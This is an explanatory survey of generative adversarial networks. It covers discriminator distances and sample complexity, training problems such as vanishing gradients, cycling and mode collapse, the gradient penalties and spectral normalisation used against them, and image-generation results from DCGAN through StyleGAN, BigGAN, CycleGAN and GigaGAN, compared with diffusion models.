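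Huang and colleagues begin with tasks that have complex outputs, such as translation. A strict loss that records only whether the whole translation matches the reference gives almost no guidance, so researchers use a softer one, such as the share of words in common. In a related theoretical setting, an answer made up of 20 yes-or-no parts has 1,048,576 possible values. The known bound on the number of training examples needed is proportional to this number for the strict loss, but only to 20 for a loss that counts the wrong parts. They acknowledge that extending such results to generative models is not straightforward.

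For images, nobody can write down a formula for "looks realistic", but the discriminator's architecture supplies one indirectly. A convolutional network's score, for example, may change little when a pen stroke shifts or bends slightly, yet the network can still detect blur. This roughly matches which differences matter to a viewer.

They compare the options by how many samples each needs for an estimate within ε, and by whether a designer can build in a view of which differences matter:

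| Measure of difference | Samples needed, up to constants | Where the designer can express what matters |
|---|---|---|
| f-divergence, model with computable probabilities | 1/ε² | Nowhere |
| f-divergence, implicit model | No general estimate from samples | Nowhere |
| Full Wasserstein distance | 1/ε^(*d*+1) | Distance between two samples |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 1/ε² | Kernel |
| Neural net distance | *p*/ε² | Discriminator |
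| Wasserstein version of the neural net distance | *p*/ε² | Discriminator and distance between two samples |

The maximum mean discrepancy compares two distributions through a *kernel*, a fixed formula for how similar two samples are. Estimating the full Wasserstein distance for 784-pixel MNIST digits at ε = 0.1 takes on the order of 10^785 samples, compared with 10^8 for a discriminator with a million parameters.

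On sample size alone, the maximum mean discrepancy would be the best choice for a GAN, because the number of samples it needs depends on neither *d* nor *p*. But a measure can be easy to estimate because it misses most of the differences that matter, and with a standard kernel this one can be very weak. For two bell curves with different centres, it shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added, even when the KL divergence between them stays the same. In earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite, generators trained on it made digits and faces with obvious artefacts.

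The figures in the table are upper bounds, and a generator may learn from a poor estimate. Huang and colleagues trained a generator directly on an approximation to the full Wasserstein distance. It produced decent but blurry digits on MNIST and no meaningful images on CIFAR-10.

### Experiments with handwritten digits

To test whether high resolution is itself an obstacle, Huang and colleagues collected 1,585 handwritten images of the digit 8 at 512×512 pixels and stretched them at random during training. The strokes are thin, so two eights share few dark pixels and comparing them pixel by pixel is nearly useless. The researchers trained a Wasserstein GAN and a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress and rebuild images by maximising a lower bound on their probability. The two models had nearly the same architecture and generated each image from only 16 random numbers.

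The GAN's digits were sharp at 32×32, 128×128 and 512×512. At high resolution the autoencoder's digits were blurry and grey, and some looked like the average of two eights. Huang and colleagues conclude that natural images are difficult because their scenes are complex rather than because they have many pixels. The evidence is a visual comparison of one simple shape, without a score.

Huang and colleagues' other experiment measures whether a model can learn that the five digits in an image must add up to 25. Of the 100,000 possible sequences of five digits, 5,631 do. They used 80% of these for training and held back the rest, and made each image by placing five MNIST digits side by side. The training objective doesn't include the rule, so a model has to learn it from the images alone. Both models took 200 random numbers as input, and a digit classifier read the digits in the images they generated.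 The comparison also included a simple baseline that draws each digit independently, according to how often it occurs.

Averaged over five runs, the GAN's sums formed the sharpest peak, centred on 25. The autoencoder's sums were more spread out and off-centre. The GAN also produced the largest share of both the training combinations and the held-out ones, so it had not simply memorised the training set. The autoencoder covered fewer combinations than even the independent baseline, which Huang and colleagues could not explain. They describe the GAN as far from solving the task. The GAN may have done best because a classifier can learn to read and add digits fairly easily, so a discriminator may be able to discover the rule too.

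Both experiments show an advantage over one particular rival method. The autoencoder's blur comes partly from its reconstruction loss, and diffusion models have since produced sharp images without a discriminator. The experiments also do not vary the discriminator, as the argument about architecture requires.

Huang and colleagues tested the discriminator's effect by replacing the generator with 100 adjustable images and training them against three kinds of discriminator. With a linear discriminator, which can only compare averages, all 100 converged to the average of the training digits. With a dense network, which connects every pixel to every unit, some images resembled digits but most were blurry or unrecognisable. With a convolutional network, none were blurry and most were recognisable. The data and training method were the same each time, so the differences came from the discriminator.

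Another comparison measured the distance between MNIST and altered copies of itself. The linear discriminator could not detect added noise, but the convolutional one could. The loss also mattered. As the digits were rotated further, the Jensen–Shannon version of the distance quickly reached its maximum with every discriminator except the linear one, while the Wasserstein version kept rising with all three. A useful training signal needs a discriminator strong enough to detect a change and a score that keeps growing as the change gets larger.

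### Discrimination against generalisation

Zhang and colleagues describe the trade-off these observations imply. The set of discriminators must be large enough that only the true distribution has a distance of zero, but small enough that the distance measured on a training set is close to the true distance.

Even with a single-neuron discriminator, a distance of zero means that the two distributions are equal, provided that the neuron's weights can take any value and its response is not a polynomial. If every such neuron has the same average output on two distributions, then so does every weighted sum of these neurons. Such sums can approximate any continuous function, so the two distributions must be equal. In the three-outcome example, a neuron that outputs max(*x* − 1, 0) gives 0 for A and B and 1 for C. Its average is 0.2 on the data and 0 for the generator that never produces C, so it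 detects the difference that the straight lines missed.

This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' result, because the distance between two very different distributions can be tiny without being zero. For the most common type of neuron, Zhang and colleagues bound a standard distance, similar to Wasserstein's, in terms of the single-neuron distance. The bound weakens rapidly as the dimension grows. Even with a perfect generator family and perfect training, it shrinks only in proportion to *m*^(−1/(*d*+3)) for *m* samples in *d* dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. Halving it takes about 8,000 times as many samples in 10 dimensions, and 2^787 times as many in MNIST's 784 dimensions. Larger networks give a stronger distance, which helps to explain why people use them although one neuron would be enough in principle.

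Zhang and colleagues bound the generalisation error, meaning how much worse the trained generator is than the best one in its family, as measured by the neural net distance. The bound falls as 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of training examples, and depends on the complexity of the discriminators, not on the size of the generator. Another version of the bound measures that complexity by the sizes of the discriminator's weights instead of its number of parameters, which suits large networks better. The dependence on discriminator complexity would explain why techniques that restrict the discriminator often improve GANs.

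The trade-off also explains why, in some experiments with generators whose probabilities can be computed, the probability of both training and test data fell as the GAN loss improved. Zhang and colleagues show that a small neural net distance guarantees a small KL divergence only if sums of discriminators can reproduce the logarithm of the density ratio. Image distributions tend to have extremely peaked densities or none at all, so the condition fails.

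*A Statistical Learning Perspective on Semi-dual Adversarial Neural Optimal Transport Solvers* (2025) reviews results for other families of discriminators, along with a *minimax lower bound* for neural networks, an error that no method can be sure to beat with a given number of samples. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) divides a GAN's error into four parts. Two come from the limits of the generator and the discriminator, and two from the finite numbers of real examples and random inputs. In this analysis, a large discriminator need not increase the error from finite data, because the *benchmark*, the class of functions used to judge the final result, also limits that error. With a modest benchmark, the error stays small. A large discriminator therefore adds less error than the plain trade-off implies.

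The trade-off also applies beyond GANs. In *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste*, Husain, De Bortoli and Nock (2026) train a discriminator to separate a finished generative model's output from real data, then use its scores to adjust how likely each sample is. In a diffusion model, this adds a correction to each denoising step. They prove that the corrected model is closer to the data, as measured by the chosen set of discriminators, and that the benefit carries over to new data if the set is well regularised. The set has to be large enough to correct the model's errors without being so large that it fits accidents of the training sample.

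The bounds in these theorems depend on how large the set of discriminators is, not on which differences it detects most easily. A dense network and a convolutional one with the same number of parameters get the same *p*/ε² bound from Arora and colleagues, yet the two led to very different digits in Huang and colleagues' test. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a small distance may mean only that the discriminators are weak, and lists as an open question which restricted distances best predict sample quality and variety. For now, this has to be tested on each kind of data, as in the audio experiments where researchers removed parts of the discriminator and had listeners rate the results. The game is general, but how well it works depends on whether the discriminator's inductive bias, the patterns its design makes easiest to learn, suits the data.

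## Which training problems follow the method into every domain?

Training can fail even when the discriminator suits the data. The generator may get no useful gradient, the two networks may cycle without converging, or the generator may produce only a few kinds of sample. These failures are explained by the game between the networks and the shapes of the real and generated distributions, so the explanations apply to sound or weather maps as much as to pictures.

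### When real and generated data do not overlap

In the earlier example of two parallel lines, which never overlap, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stayed at log 2 however close the generated points came to the real ones, so it gave the generator no gradient to learn from.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) argue in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that this lack of overlap is the normal case. A generator with 100 random inputs can vary its output in at most 100 independent ways, so its samples fill no volume in a space with thousands of pixel dimensions. Real images probably fill none either. Two such sets typically overlap very little, as two crossing sheets of paper meet only along a line. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a discriminator can then separate the sets perfectly while its output stays constant around almost every sample, which leaves the generator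 without a gradient. If the actual discriminator is within ε of this perfect one, the gradient of the minimax loss is smaller than *M*ε/(1 − ε), where *M* limits how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters.

They tested this on DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN for images. After 1, 10 or 25 passes through the training data, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's error quickly fell towards zero, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose samples looked very good. In one case, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator updates.

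The non-saturating loss keeps the gradient large but makes it erratic. When Arjovsky and Bottou repeated the experiment with this loss, the gradient grew in both size and variance as the discriminator improved, and the resulting updates made the samples worse. In their theoretical explanation, they treat the discriminator's errors as independent random noise, an assumption they admit is too strong.

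One proposed remedy is to add random noise to both real and generated samples before the discriminator receives them. The noise spreads out the two thin sets until they overlap, and it can then be reduced gradually during training. Another is to switch to the Wasserstein distance.

### The Wasserstein critic and its gradient penalty

A Wasserstein critic must be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce on a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every critic weight to the range −0.01 to 0.01 after each update, and updated the critic five times for each generator update. They called clipping a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint but kept it because it was simple. With the constraint in place, training the critic for longer makes the generator's gradient more reliable, and the critic's loss tracks sample quality.

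Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping biases the critic towards overly simple functions. In a 12-layer critic, the gradient grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at each of the three clipping limits they tried. They replaced clipping with a penalty, and the resulting method is called WGAN-GP:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\lVert \nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x}) \rVert - 1)^2\big]$$

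Here $\hat{x}$ is a random point on the straight line between a real and a generated sample, and λ is 10. The target is 1 because the best critic has a slope of 1 almost everywhere on the real and generated data.

To test how much tuning the method needs, Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random network designs and trained each on ImageNet pictures at 32×32 pixels. They counted a design as successful if its Inception Score was above 5. By that criterion, 147 designs worked only with WGAN-GP, 42 worked with both WGAN-GP and the original loss, 11 worked with neither, and none worked only with the original loss. They caution that the set is not a representative sample of useful designs.

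The gradient penalty adds computation to each critic update, because training must differentiate the gradient it contains. It also rules out batch normalisation in the critic, because that common technique makes each sample's score depend on the others in the batch. On CIFAR-10, WGAN-GP took more computing time than DCGAN to converge, though its score was steadier at the end.

### Two networks that circle each other

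A useful gradient does not ensure that training settles. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, show this with the *Dirac-GAN*, which has only two parameters. All the real data lie at the point 0 on a line, and the generator always produces the point θ. The discriminator's raw score at *x* is ψ*x*, so its only parameter is the slope ψ. If both networks update at the same time on the minimax loss, with step size *h*, the updates are

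$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + h\,s\,\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - h\,s\,\theta, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\psi\theta}}$$

where *s* is the probability of being real that the discriminator gives the generated sample. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, with *s* = ½. Squaring and adding the two updates shows that each step multiplies θ² + ψ² by exactly 1 + *h*²*s*². This factor is always greater than 1, so the pair moves away from the equilibrium at every step.

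Close to the equilibrium, each step multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + *h*²*f*′(0)²), where *f*′(0) is the slope of the loss at a score of zero. The slope is ½ for this loss, so the factor is 1.118 for *h* = 1. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. For *h* = 0.1 the factor is 1.00125, which still multiplies a small distance by 3.5 over 1,000 steps.

The table starts from θ = 1 and ψ = 0 with *h* = 1. Its last three columns add a penalty, which the next subsection explains.

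| Step | θ | ψ | Distance | θ with penalty | ψ with penalty | Distance with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.12 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.81 | −0.88 | 1.20 | 0.81 | −0.38 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.52 | −1.14 | 1.26 | 0.65 | −0.34 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.12 | −1.33 | 1.33 | 0.50 | −0.29 | 0.58 |
| 5 | −0.50 | −1.38 | 1.47 | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.43 |

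Without the penalty, the generator has almost reached the data at step 4, but the discriminator's slope is steep by then, so the next update carries the generator past 0 to −0.50. The slope changes sign only at step 7, when the generator is far past the data.

If the networks update in turn, as in most GANs, they settle into a stable cycle around the equilibrium instead of converging to it. Mescheder and colleagues trace the problem to data that lie on a thin set, because nothing then pushes the discriminator to become flat around the data. An earlier proof that they cite shows that training converges if it starts near the equilibrium and both the data and the generator's output fill a volume.

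The Wasserstein distance does not solve this problem. In the Dirac-GAN, the best critic's slope has to jump between 1 and −1 whenever the generator crosses 0, and a fixed number of critic updates is not enough to make that jump. WGAN-GP also fails to converge here, because its penalty still pushes the slope toward 1 when the generator already matches the data. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP nevertheless works in practice.

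### The R1 penalty

Mescheder and colleagues' remedy is to penalise any slope at the real data:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\big[\lVert \nabla_x D(x) \rVert^2\big]$$

The Dirac-GAN's discriminator has the slope ψ everywhere, so the penalty is γψ²/2 and its update gains the term −*h*γψ. The behaviour near the equilibrium depends on the eigenvalues of the linearised updates, which are

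$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac{1}{4}}$$

Each step multiplies a small displacement by 1 + *h*λ, and training converges if the magnitude of this factor is below 1. An imaginary part in λ produces rotation. Without a penalty, λ = ±*i*/2 and the magnitude is √(1 + *h*²/4), as before. With γ = 1, the square root in λ is zero, both eigenvalues are −½ and the rotation stops. For *h* = 1, the distance then shrinks by a factor that approaches ½ per step. The last three columns of the table use these settings. After ten steps, the distance is 0.05 with the penalty and 2.50 without it.

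A weak penalty also needs a small step size. With γ = 0.2, the magnitude is 1.02 for *h* = 1, so the pair still spirals outward. For *h* = 0.1, the magnitude is 0.991, so the pair converges.

Mescheder and colleagues extend the result to general GANs and to R2, the same penalty applied to generated samples. This local guarantee holds when training starts near an equilibrium, the generator can match the data, and the discriminator detects any deviation. In their experiments on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1024×1024 pixels, training quickly led to mode collapse without a penalty but stayed stable with R1.

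Like WGAN-GP's penalty, R1 and R2 require a second differentiation, and the extra computation becomes a burden with very large discriminators. *AgentGarten* (2026) avoids this step by freezing most of the discriminator and training only its final part, which still gives the exact penalty. Approximations that take less compute can do worse, as in *ROAD* (2026), where one gave a higher FID than standard R1 on a one-step image generator.

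### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation limits the discriminator's slope without a penalty. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen any input. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) divide each matrix by this value in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*. Neither the layers nor the usual steps between them can then stretch their input, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. They estimate the value with power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, and one round per update is enough.

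On CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation took 10–20% more time than weight normalisation, a simpler rescaling of the weights, and far less than WGAN-GP. With the same type of network, its FID was 29.3, compared with 40.2 for WGAN-GP and 42.6 for weight clipping. It also worked at high learning rates where WGAN-GP failed. On ImageNet, GANs without normalisation collapsed at the start of training, while the GAN with spectral normalisation kept improving.

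Spectral normalisation limits the discriminator's slope everywhere, but it doesn't push the slope to zero at the real data as R1 does, and that push is what stops the Dirac-GAN from cycling.

### How mode collapse arises

A mode is a cluster of similar examples, such as all the images of one digit in MNIST. If the discriminator stayed fixed, the generator's best response would be to produce only the sample that scores highest. Alternating updates between the two networks normally prevents this. But if the generator changes too much between discriminator updates, its output can crowd into one mode, then move to another when the discriminator lowers the first mode's score.

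The non-saturating loss adds to the problem. Arjovsky and Bottou show that, when the discriminator is optimal, the loss has the same gradient as KL($p_g$ ‖ $p_{\text{data}}$) − 2 JSD. This KL term heavily penalises unrealistic samples but barely penalises the generator for leaving out real ones. In the three-outcome example, if the generator never produces C but keeps A and B in the right proportion, the term is only log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. KL($p_{\text{data}}$ ‖ $p_g$), which maximum likelihood minimises, is infinite in the same case.

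Overfitting is another cause. In *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) consider a generated sample very close to a real one. If the discriminator's scores for the two differ by 0.5 over a distance of 0.01, its average slope between them is 50. A slope this steep can dominate the batch's average gradient and make the generator move many unrelated samples in the same direction. They point out that R1 does not prevent this, since it penalises the slope only at real examples, and they propose penalising it along paths between real and generated samples.

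### The birthday-paradox test

Mode collapse is hard to measure because nobody can look through hundreds of thousands of images for repeats. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimate a generator's variety from a much smaller sample. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible dates. If a generator produces *N* images equally often, the chance of a duplicate among *s* samples is about 1 − e^(−*s*²/2*N*), which becomes substantial when *s* reaches about √*N*. The test has four steps:

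1. Draw *s* samples from the generator.
2. Let a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new samples. If duplicates turn up about half the time, the generator produces roughly *s*² different images.

The face experiments used CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. A batch of about 400 DCGAN samples had a 50% chance of containing a duplicate, which suggests that the model could produce no more than 160,000 distinct faces. The formula itself gives about 115,000. Both figures are smaller than the training set, but the closest training photographs showed different faces, so the generator had not memorised them. For ALI, a GAN that also learns to turn images back into random inputs, the same chance of a duplicate took about 1,000 samples, which suggests a million faces.

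In a test on CIFAR-10, a GAN that generates images by class produced duplicates within about 500 samples for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, but within only 50 for cars and frogs. Duplicates within 50 samples imply about 2,500 distinct images, fewer than the 6,000 in the dataset for each class.

Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of increasing size, which they call a crude first test. The estimated variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as the theory of finite discriminators predicts. ALI's advantage has no theoretical guarantee either, since *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) proves that GANs of this type can also come close to the optimum while producing limited variety.

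The test can mislead if a generator produces one image 10% of the time and an enormous variety otherwise, though that would also be a failure of the generator. It doesn't work well on blurry samples, because people can't tell whether two of them show the same image. In principle it applies to any data in which people can recognise near-duplicates, but this is much easier with faces than with rows of a table.

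### Paired losses

Another remedy for mode collapse changes the question that the discriminator answers. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, trains it to estimate the probability that a real example is more realistic than a generated one. With *C* as the raw score, the discriminator and the generator minimise

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(C(x_{\text{real}}) - C(x_{\text{gen}}))\big], \qquad L_G = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(C(x_{\text{gen}}) - C(x_{\text{real}}))\big]$$

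where σ turns a score into a probability. In an ordinary GAN, real examples contribute almost nothing to the discriminator's gradient once it classifies them confidently, so it stops learning what real data look like. In a paired loss they still count whenever a generated sample scores nearly as high. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments, a variant that compares each sample with the average of the opposite kind, combined with a gradient penalty, made better images than WGAN-GP with one discriminator update per generator update instead of five.

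*Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (2020) gives a theoretical reason for using paired losses against mode collapse. With the original GAN loss, the generator's objective has exponentially many bad local minima, each a form of mode collapse, while the paired loss has none. An ordinary discriminator can separate all real samples from all generated ones with a single boundary, so the generator can fool it by moving every sample just across that boundary, wherever it lands. A paired loss prevents this by comparing each generated sample with real ones.

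Pairing does not stop cycling, however. In the Dirac-GAN the real example always scores 0, so the difference between the two scores is just ψθ and the game is the same as before apart from a constant. Paired losses therefore still need a gradient penalty, which adds computation. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025), a GAN trained on images with 1,000 modes recovered all of them with a paired loss plus R1 and R2, but 693 with the original loss and the same penalties. *GAS* (2025) uses a paired loss with both penalties to speed up diffusion models.

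### What recent work still reports

These problems still shape how researchers train GANs on new kinds of data. *Genome-to-Image Translation* (2026), which generates pictures of bacterial colonies from DNA sequences, uses WGAN-GP because real and generated images overlap little early in training and a standard GAN would risk vanishing gradients and mode collapse. *A Wasserstein GAN-based climate scenario generator for risk management and insurance* (2026) names mode collapse as a main challenge and reports that Wasserstein training still needs careful tuning. The discriminator also tends to memorise the training maps because there are few of them. This paper's system combines a gradient penalty, spectral normalisation, random alterations of the maps and five discriminator updates per generator update.

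Cycling and forgetting also arise when the generator is a language model. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) counters them by training the discriminator on a mix of recent and older outputs and updating it only when its accuracy falls below a threshold.

Mode collapse is the most persistent of the three problems. In *One Pass Is Not Enough*, Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues (2026) call it the central concern with adversarial training and show that a good FID can hide it. On CIFAR-10, the GAN StyleGAN-XL has a slightly better FID than the diffusion model EDM (1.86 versus 1.96, where lower is better). But its recall, the share of the real data's variety that a generator covers, is 0.467, compared with 0.618 for EDM.

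Stable training does not guarantee variety either. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) observes that most stabilisers act on the discriminator or the training dynamics and do not control how the generator uses its random input, so large regions of that input can still produce nearly identical samples. Limited variety also occurs outside GANs. In Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues' comparison, a one-step consistency model, which is related to diffusion models and trained without a discriminator, had a recall of only 0.419.

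## How well has it worked for images?

GANs have had their greatest success with images. The 2014 samples were small and crude, but within six years GANs produced faces that people could not tell from photographs. Most of the improvements relied on properties of pictures, such as that nearby pixels are usually related and that a shrunken picture still shows the same scene. Diffusion models took the lead in 2021. Since 2025, GANs have competed with several new kinds of model that also produce an image in one pass, and the best of these now have lower FIDs than GANs.

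### Convolutional networks and growing resolution

Earlier attempts to scale up GANs with convolutional networks had failed before Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) introduced DCGAN in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their generator turns 100 random numbers into a 4×4 grid with 1,024 values at each position, then doubles the grid's width and height four times to produce a 64×64 picture. The discriminator shrinks a picture in the same way. Both networks apply each filter at every position, so they don't have to learn to handle an edge separately for each one. After a broad search, Radford, Metz and Chintala recommended dropping fully connected hidden layers, letting the convolutions learn how to resize the grid, and using batch normalisation in both networks.

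Radford, Metz and Chintala trained their model, DCGAN, on about three million photographs of bedrooms, and separately on faces. To test what the discriminator learned, they trained one on ImageNet pictures and used its internal features as input to a simple classifier for CIFAR-10. The classifier reached 82.8% accuracy, against 80.6% for a strong baseline built on clustering, although the discriminator had never trained on CIFAR-10. The generator's input also had some structure. Taking the average input for smiling women, subtracting the one for neutral women and adding the one for neutral men produced smiling men. Training was still fragile, and long runs sometimes ended in partial collapse.

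Higher resolution made the discriminator's task easier, because fine detail helps it tell generated images from real ones, and memory limits allowed only small batches. *Progressive Growing of GANs* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) avoided both problems for most of the training by starting with 4×4 images and adding layers to both networks in stages, blending each one in gradually, until the generator produced faces at 1024×1024. The networks therefore learned the overall layout of a face before its skin texture. Karras and colleagues estimated that this was 5.4 times faster than training the full-size networks from the start.

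### Style control

StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, changed how the random input enters the generator. A small *mapping network* turns the random numbers into a list of 512 numbers, the *style*. The generator starts from a fixed 4×4 grid, and at every layer the style sets the average and spread of each feature. Separate random noise at each layer supplies details such as the exact placement of hairs.

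Because each layer receives the style separately, a user can take the style for some layers from one face and for the rest from another. The layers at 4×4 and 8×8 resolution control pose, hairstyle and face shape, those at 16×16 and 32×32 control smaller facial features, and the remaining layers mostly control colour.

StyleGAN lowered the FID from the progressive GAN's 8.04 to 4.40 on FFHQ, a new set of 70,000 face photographs. Most of the improvement came from better tuning and smoother resizing, which brought the score to 5.25 before the new design was added. The new design's main benefit was control over the images. The follow-up, StyleGAN2, reached 2.84 in 2019 and dropped progressive growing, which had caused details such as teeth to stay in place while the face turned.

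In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) tested whether people could tell StyleGAN2's faces from real ones. The 315 participants were 48.2% accurate, slightly below chance. The test suited StyleGAN2 because the faces had mostly uniform backgrounds, and the model's training photographs, from FFHQ, are aligned and show one kind of object.

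The mapping network remains a weak point. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues note that small changes in the style greatly affect the image, yet the network has to get the style right in a single pass. They replaced the network with a small block that refines the style repeatedly, which improved the FID from 4.99 to 4.79 and recall from 0.507 to 0.565 on a set of animal faces.

### Scale and labels

ImageNet images, which span 1,000 classes of animals, objects and scenes, are much harder to generate than faces. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained BigGAN on them in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. They supplied the class label to every block of the generator and to the discriminator, and enlarged both the networks and the batches. Batches eight times larger raised the Inception Score by 46%, and layers 50% wider raised it by a further 21%. At 128×128, the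 FID fell from the previous best of about 18.6 to 7.4.

BigGAN also popularised the *truncation trick*. The generator trains on random numbers from a bell curve, but when it produces images, the user redraws any number that is too far from zero. Lowering the threshold for redrawing makes the images more realistic and more typical of their class, but less varied.

Training remained unstable at large scale. BigGAN's training eventually collapsed, and Brock and colleagues used the networks saved before the collapse. Penalising the discriminator strongly enough prevented the collapse but sharply reduced image quality.

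### Translating one image into another

A conditional GAN can take a whole image as its input, for example to turn a map into an aerial photograph. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) built a general system for such tasks, pix2pix, in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*. It trains on pairs of images and adds a reconstruction loss with a weight of 100 to the adversarial loss. The reconstruction loss is the average absolute difference between the generated image and the correct one.

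The reconstruction loss gets the broad layout right, so the discriminator only has to enforce realistic detail. Isola and colleagues therefore used a *patch discriminator*, a small convolutional network that scores every overlapping patch separately and averages the scores. This design assumes pixels further apart than one patch are independent, which lets the same discriminator work on pictures of any size.

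They tested the patch size on street scenes generated from maps that label each pixel as road, car, building and so on. They then used a separate network, trained on real photographs, to predict the labels from the generated scenes.

| Patch size in pixels | Share of pixels with the correct label |
|---|---|
| 1×1 | 0.39 |
| 16×16 | 0.65 |
| 70×70 | 0.66 |
| 286×286 (whole image) | 0.42 |
| Real photographs, for comparison | 0.80 |

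In pix2pix, a discriminator that judges single pixels affects only the colours, and one that judges 16×16 patches leaves a tiled pattern that hardly affects the evaluation score. A discriminator that judges the whole image did worse, perhaps because it has many more parameters and is harder to train. Human judges took pix2pix's aerial photographs for real in 18.9% of trials, compared with 0.8% for a model trained on the reconstruction loss alone.

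Pairs are often impossible to collect. Nobody has photographs of the same horse as a horse and as a zebra. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) removed the need for them with CycleGAN, in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. One generator, *G*, turns horses into zebras, another, *F*, turns zebras into horses, and each has its own patch discriminator. The discriminators ensure only that the outputs look like zebras or horses in general, so *G* could turn a standing horse into an unrelated running zebra. The *cycle loss* therefore requires a round trip to return the original picture:

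$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_y\big[\lVert G(F(y)) - y \rVert_1\big]$$

Here *x* is a horse picture, *y* a zebra picture, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences between pixels.

CycleGAN fooled human judges in about a quarter of trials on maps and aerial photographs, while earlier unpaired methods almost never did. On street scenes, its per-pixel accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.71 for pix2pix. It worked well for changes of colour and texture but usually failed when the shape had to change, as when turning dogs into cats.

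The cycle loss does not fully determine the translation. Any scheme that pairs each horse with a different zebra satisfies it, provided *F* reverses the pairing, so the result also depends on the networks' tendency to keep the layout of the input. The networks can also satisfy the loss by hiding information in the translated image. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) showed in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that a generator turning aerial photographs into maps stored detail missing from the visible map in a nearly invisible pattern, which the other generator used to rebuild the photograph.

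### How diffusion models overtook GANs

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), of OpenAI, published an influential comparison of the two kinds of model, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. They suspected that GANs led partly because researchers had refined their architectures for years, and partly because GANs give up variety for realism, so they improved the diffusion network and gave diffusion models a similar trade-off. Their method, *classifier guidance*, trains a classifier on noisy images and uses the gradient of its output at each denoising step to push the picture towards the requested class. A scale factor sets the strength of the push.

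| ImageNet at 256×256 | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion without guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion with guidance | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

Precision, the counterpart of recall, is the share of generated images that look realistic. Without guidance, the diffusion model had a higher (worse) FID than BigGAN but more than twice the recall. Guidance made its images more realistic but reduced recall somewhat, and it brought the FID below BigGAN's. BigGAN still had higher precision, and at 128×128 the guided model could not match it beyond a certain level of precision.

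The best diffusion result needed 250 denoising steps, each with one pass through the diffusion network and one through the classifier, while BigGAN needed a single pass. With 25 steps, the FID was still 5.44.

Dhariwal and Nichol argued that diffusion models are preferable because they cover more of the data, train on a fixed objective instead of against a changing opponent, and are easy to scale. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, also attribute the decline of GANs to unstable training and limited scalability. They trace part of the instability to the objective, because many different generators can do equally well against a discriminator, whereas a diffusion or autoregressive model has a single correct answer to learn.

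### Larger and simpler GANs

In *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023), Kang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether GANs could scale to the general text-to-image task. Simply enlarging StyleGAN2 made training unstable. Their model, GigaGAN, has a billion parameters and selects its convolutional filters according to the caption. It also uses attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. Its discriminator evaluates the picture at several resolutions.

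On captions from the COCO collection of photographs, GigaGAN had an FID of 9.09, compared with 9.62 for the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5. It made a 512×512 picture in 0.13 seconds, while Stable Diffusion took 2.9 seconds. Kang and colleagues acknowledged that GigaGAN's pictures did not yet look as good as those of DALL·E 2, a commercial diffusion system. GANs could scale, but only with many specialised components, and most large text-to-image systems continued to use diffusion.

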